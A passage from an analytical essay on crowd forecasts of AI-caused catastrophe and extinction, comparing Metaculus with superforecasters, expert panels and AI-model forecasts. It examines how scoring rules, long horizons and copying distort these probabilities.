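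The reply works less well for the numbers that Dickens started with. For 12.16% and 0.3% to be consistent, extinction would have to follow only 2.5% of 95% falls, and the Metaculus forecasters who considered nearly that question said 22%. Definitions therefore explain some of the fortyfold gap, but not all of it:

| Source of the gap | Factor |
|---|---|
| Community prediction instead of Metaculus Prediction (12.16% against 3.66%) | 3.3 |
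| A 95% fall instead of extinction (using 22%) | 4.5 |
| Left over | 2.7 |

The remainder could easily come from different people answering the questions. In January 2025, the middle half of forecasts on jzima's extinction question ranged from 0.1% to 8%, which is too wide to rule that out.

By October 2025, this contradiction had largely gone, at least for AI. Multiplying the implied 2.3% chance of a 95% fall by 22% gives a 0.5% chance of extinction through AI, well below the 1% forecast for extinction from all causes. But the forecast on lbiii's direct question, whether AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, was 2%, four times as high as the calculated 0.5%. The two events are almost identical, so most of the gap probably comes from who answered each question.

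### Superforecasters, experts and AI models

The Forecasting Research Institute also regularly asks a panel of experts questions about AI. The experts gave a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's post *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The same post introduces a dashboard of forecasts by four leading AI models.

Metaculus's Ragnarök series implies a 9.2% probability by 2100, less than twice the panel's 5% for the same deadline. The panel's 0.3% is for a different deadline, so comparing it with the 9.2% makes Metaculus look thirty times as pessimistic. The next table uses only forecasts for 2100.

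| Forecasters | Date | AI catastrophe kills at least 10% | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | 12% | 3% |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | 9.2% (calculated) | 2% (direct question) |
| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | 5% | – |
| Four AI models | September 2026 | 12.3% | – |

For both events, the Metaculus crowd's forecast is between those of the tournament's superforecasters and experts, and closer to the experts'. The forecasts were made up to four years apart, and AI changed enormously in that time, so some of the differences between groups may be due to timing. The AI models' forecasts of a catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

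Metaculus forecasters and the panel disagree about where the danger comes from. Metaculus forecasters gave a 33% chance that some catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the panel gave 10% and the superforecasters about 9%. AI accounted for half of the panel's total, at 5%, but only 28% of the Metaculus total. The Metaculus figure for AI is high mainly because its forecasters expect more catastrophes of every kind, so when people quote it as a measure of the crowd's fear of AI, it also partly reflects fear of nuclear war and pandemics.

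## Whether the questions can be settled and reward honest answers

A Metaculus administrator settles a question about an election by looking up the result, and the site then scores everyone who forecast on it. Many of the questions behind a crowd p(doom) run until 2100 or 2300, and some possible outcomes would leave nobody to settle them. These problems make some of the forecasts hard to interpret and give forecasters odd reasons to enter one number over another.

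### Who decides what counts as "positive"

The question on a positive transition to a world with superhuman AI closes on 1 January 2300, and whoever runs Metaculus then will have to resolve it. Metaculus tells question writers to ask about objective facts, and gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a question that is too ambiguous. "Positive" is at least as ambiguous as "collapse". Suppose AI has cured every disease and ten billion people live in comfort, but AI systems make all the important political decisions. Someone who judges a world by how happy people are would probably answer yes, while someone who cares most about self-government might answer no. Bostrom's essay in the background text can't settle this, because the resolution criteria override the background. Unless the criteria define a measure of "positive", whoever resolves the question must pick a moral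 theory or annul the question for unclear wording.

The long wait makes this harder. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* gives the example of a question that relies on a news outlet that later closes. Metaculus administrators try to find an equivalent source in such cases, but concepts can go out of date too. If most people in 2300 are uploaded minds, for example, it may be unclear whether humanity has survived. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, but it makes exceptions for important ones, and this question would surely need one.

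The same opinion can also produce different forecasts depending on how Metaculus treats the question if superhuman AI never arrives. A forecaster might think there's a 60% chance that it arrives by 2300, and a 30% chance that it arrives and goes well. If the question would resolve No without such AI, they should enter 30%. If Metaculus would annul the question instead, they should enter 50%, because only the worlds with superhuman AI would affect their score, and they expect half of those to go well.

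jzima's question on extinction before 2100 can't resolve as Yes, because no administrator would be alive to enter that answer. Metaculus warns question writers about the opposite defect, where a question has no clear way to resolve as No and so can only end in Yes or an annulment. The question on when the last human would die after an AI catastrophe is worse, because none of its 71 forecasters can expect a score. Metaculus schedules its resolution for 2300. If humans are still alive then, the question's assumption has failed, and if they aren't, nobody can award the points.

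### Why the best answer may not be the honest one

Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Suppose someone believes that an event has probability *p* and reports *q*. They score ln *q* if it happens and ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. Both numbers are negative, and closer to zero is better. Their expected score is:

*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

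The slope of this expression with respect to *q* is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero when *q* = *p*. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting their true belief, which makes this a proper scoring rule.

If the event is human extinction, nobody receives the first part of the score. Only (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*) remains, which is highest at *q* = 0. A forecaster who believes the probability is 20% has an expected score of −0.179 if they report 20% and −0.008 if they report 1%.

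Metaculus now uses the Baseline score, which rescales this logarithm so that an answer of 50% scores 0 and a perfect answer scores 100. The table shows the score that someone who believes there is a 20% chance of extinction can expect at a single point in time.

| Forecast entered | Score if humans survive | Score if they don't | Expected score if both count | Expected score if extinction doesn't count |
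|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +68 | −132 | +28 | +54 |
| 1% | +99 | −564 | −34 | +79 |
| 0.1% (the minimum) | +100 | −897 | −99 | +80 |

The Peer score has the same flaw. If everyone else has entered 1%, a forecaster who honestly enters 20% will score about 21 points less than they do if humanity survives, and will get no points for being closer to the truth if it doesn't.

Metaculus averages scores over a question's whole lifetime and counts any time left after an early resolution as zero. This keeps the scoring rule proper on ordinary questions, because a forecaster still does best at each moment by entering the probability they believe. It doesn't help with extinction, which would remove the whole score, including the part for the years before it.

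Metaculus prefers logarithmic scores to Brier scores partly because they are more sensitive to probabilities below 10% or above 90%, where many of the most consequential events lie. Most of that sensitivity comes from the large penalty for being confidently wrong. A forecaster who enters 0.1% on the extinction question never receives that penalty, because extinction would leave no one to penalize.

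The effect is weaker for catastrophes that leave people alive to run the site. If Metaculus would still award scores in half of the futures where a catastrophe happens, someone who believes the risk is 20% would maximize their expected score by entering 11%. If it would award them in nine-tenths of those futures, the best entry would be 18%. The scoring therefore barely affects the Ragnarök question, on a 10% fall in population, but fully affects the extinction question. This could explain some of the gap between the two forecasts.

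The same flaw pushes the forecast up on the positive-transition question. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 50% chance of a good outcome, a 20% chance of a bad one that people survive, and a 30% chance of extinction. Their honest answer is 50%. With extinction removed, their expected score is 0.5 ln *q* + 0.2 ln(1 − *q*), which is highest at 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. On the Baseline scale, they would expect about 10 points from entering 71% and none from entering 50%. If everyone reasoned like this, the remaining 29% would cover only bad futures that people survive, so reading it as the crowd's p(doom) would leave out extinction.

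### Whether forecasters exploit this

In a comment on the extinction question that they called "pseudo humorous", at least one user recommended forecasting the lowest possible probability, since it earns the most points if humanity survives and nobody will care about the result otherwise. Linch, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought that some forecasters took such jokes seriously, or were at least flippant about accuracy on long-term questions. Linch also complained that forecasters get almost no useful feedback on existential risk, and thought that one of Linch's own comments had arguably moved a community estimate by about 10%. On the other hand, Linch argued that Metaculus's errors are visible because it publishes its numbers, while other sources may have larger errors that nobody can see.

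Another commenter replied that the strategy makes little sense for 2100, because by then the forecaster will almost certainly be dead, or Metaculus will be gone, or the points will have lost their value. Someone estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus still exists, a 1% chance that a given user is alive, and a 15% chance that they would still care, which together give roughly one in ten thousand. A further reply said the chance of being alive should be higher. Even so, hardly anyone would answer dishonestly or spend an afternoon researching the question for a reward this unlikely. The commenter who doubted the strategy for 2100 thought gaming might matter more on questions with shorter horizons. The question on extinction within five years of AGI closes in 2036, when most of its forecasters will expect to be alive if humanity is.

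Metaculus co-founder Anthony Aguirre once answered a related objection about the forecast of how many months would pass between AGI and superintelligence, which at the time gave about a 20% chance to more than 60 months. A critic expected the bets to be "basically random" because a long bet ties up money and points become worthless after a singularity. Aguirre replied that Metaculus isn't a prediction market, so there are no assets to tie up. He added that most of the top forecasters knew the arguments about AI, but accepted that every prediction system has some skewed incentives. His reply addresses the concern about tying up money, but not the problem that forecasters can't receive a score if humanity is extinct, which wasn't at issue on that question.

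In a discussion of why Metaculus was so much less worried than the Samotsvety forecasters, one participant mentioned the jokes about scoring and said the effect could be minimal. The forecasts support that view. On lbiii's question about AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, the mean was far above the median, so some people entered high numbers despite the incentive to go low. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave even lower forecasts than the Metaculus crowd under a scoring method that didn't depend on anyone surviving until 2100, which suggests that forecasts can be low without gaming.

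### Shallow forecasts and copied ones

Lack of effort is probably a bigger problem. Eli Lifland gave little weight to Metaculus on AI, mainly because it rewards people for making very shallow forecasts on a huge number of questions. He guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading Joe Carlsmith's long report on existential risk from power-seeking AI. Another forecaster replied that Lifland was tenth on the leaderboard that rewarded volume and was still about as accurate as the whole community, so people who make many forecasts needn't make bad ones.

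Sempere and Lawsen (2021) made a similar complaint about the old points system in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. One of them, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by entering the community median on every question. They also found that at least one of the top ten forecasters had done worse per question than the community prediction. They worried that copying makes the crowd slow to respond to news, because people lazy enough to copy also tend not to update their forecasts. But they saw little harm in newcomers starting near the median and adjusting it a little, since those adjustments may improve the forecast.

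Metaculus has since replaced the points, but its Baseline leaderboard adds up scores across questions, which Metaculus says keeps rewarding people for making more accurate forecasts. An unanswered question earns 0, while the average Baseline score was +13 in November 2023, so answering one more question usually raises a forecaster's total. Metaculus staff have acknowledged that constantly copying the community prediction would earn a high total. Their main defence is to hide that prediction when a question opens. It seems to have been hidden for one day out of 82 years on jzima's question, and for three days on lbiii's.

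The 1,800 people who answered the extinction question may represent far fewer independent judgements, because some may have copied the 1% they saw on the screen.

Sempere and Lawsen also argued that competitions based on relative accuracy discourage people from sharing what they know. That seems a minor worry here because few people expect to collect a reward, and jzima's question had 371 comments by October 2025.

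### What the accuracy record covers

Metaculus reviewed 64 resolved yes/no questions about AI, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users. The community prediction had a Brier score of 0.207, close to the 0.210 from the analysis described earlier. A critic had called the crowd's performance "near chance", but Metaculus replied that a forecaster who knew the true odds would, on average, score worse than 0.207 on questions with odds between 30% and 70%. Metaculus also simulated the 64 questions as if every community forecast gave exactly the right odds, and the score was still worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations.

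The crowd did better on 88 questions about dates and quantities. Its average error was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for someone who spread their probability evenly over the whole range, so the crowd clearly knows something about AI. This error is the Brier score averaged over every possible cut-off, which makes it roughly comparable with the yes/no results.

These averages are of very little help in judging whether a forecast of 1% should have been 5%. For a question about extinction, that fivefold error would be very serious. But if the true probability is 5%, answering 1% makes the expected Brier score only 0.0016 worse, about half the difference between 0.207 and 0.210.

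Metaculus's long-range accuracy is also untested, because the site launched in 2015 and its forecasts can't yet be checked over more than about eleven years. Dickens's post on existential risk forecasts cites an analysis by niplav, which found that Metaculus forecasts get less accurate as the time to resolution grows. It also cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser, who found no good data on long-range forecasters. Nobody knows whether people who are good at forecasting next year are also good at forecasting 2100.

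Even short-range forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18. The table lists some of the misses.

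| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
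| AI solves a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The leading forecasters still hadn't caught up with AI progress by the summer of 2026. Alexander reports that they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. The four misses in the table aren't independent, though. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and people who bet that it wouldn't would have been wrong about many things at once. Most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet greatly affect employment or economic growth.

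Metaculus forecasters thought an early AGI much riskier than a late one. Anyone who agrees and then learns that AGI is coming sooner than they expected has to raise their overall estimate of the danger, even though underestimating the speed of AI doesn't necessarily mean underestimating its danger.

### Attempts to fix the incentives

The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions, which means forecasters earn points by predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This lets the organisers pay forecasters within months, while they are still alive. The hope is that careful people will converge on the truth because they expect other careful people to do the same.

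Participants could also converge on any other number that everybody expects. One critic suggested that they would do best to agree on an answer in advance, or to choose something obvious like 50% if they couldn't communicate. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%, so 5% was a candidate, but the superforecasters didn't converge on it. The superforecasters in the top fifth at predicting others' answers put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.088%, about a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. People who predict others' answers well also tend to do well on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether that holds for questions about 2100.

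Another way to shorten the wait is to resolve a question with a later forecast. Metaculus (2018) asks whether Metaculus will predict, by 2040, that AI still poses a global catastrophic risk. The forecast was 74% around 2021, with 108 forecasts, and later 85%, with 145 forecasters. The question is scheduled to resolve in July 2040, so many participants can expect to see their scores. But the forecast measures what forecasters expect a future crowd to believe, and that crowd may be wrong. Anyone who wanted a particular answer could also recruit people to forecast on whichever question decides the result. If that question had 400 forecasters, about 20 recruits would be enough. If AI kills everyone before 2040, nobody gets a score for this question either.

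Resolution councils help with vague wording. For questions that might be among the most important 1% on the site, Metaculus can name a person or group to choose the answer that best fits the criteria. A council could decide whether a transition was "positive", though none of its original members would still be serving by 2300. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned, uses a council to resolve many of its questions. It marks others as probably unresolvable, including one on the risk of extinction or permanent AI takeover from the first training run ten times the size of GPT-4's. A council could rule on that question, but it "wouldn't necessarily have more information than other forecasters".

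Most of the items on that list are nearer-term indicators, such as when at least 15% of new US patents will be for designs generated mainly by AI. The 75 questions that McCaslin and colleagues collected serve a similar purpose. Forecasters can learn from indicators like these within a few years, but they still have to decide how much each result should change their estimate of extinction risk, and nobody can score that step. Choosing the right indicators is also hard. The item with the lowest importance rating on the list was the year in which AI would solve a Millennium problem.

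The Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard avoids the incentive problem by using forecasts from AI models, which aren't competing for a place on a leaderboard. It uses at most one model from each family and reports the median of the four forecasts. On 10 September 2026, the median was a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe within 12 months and a 0.47% chance of one by the end of 2030. The institute can update these figures often and cover many dates and levels of harm without tiring human forecasters. In July 2026, a model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark, which is good evidence of skill on ordinary questions.

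The evidence is weaker for questions about AI itself. According to Alexander, AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, as human forecasters have, and in a test about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The dashboard's forecast of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when conditioned on AI capabilities improving faster over the next six months than each model had forecast. That multiplier depends on predicting AI progress and on conditional forecasting, both of which Alexander describes as weak skills.
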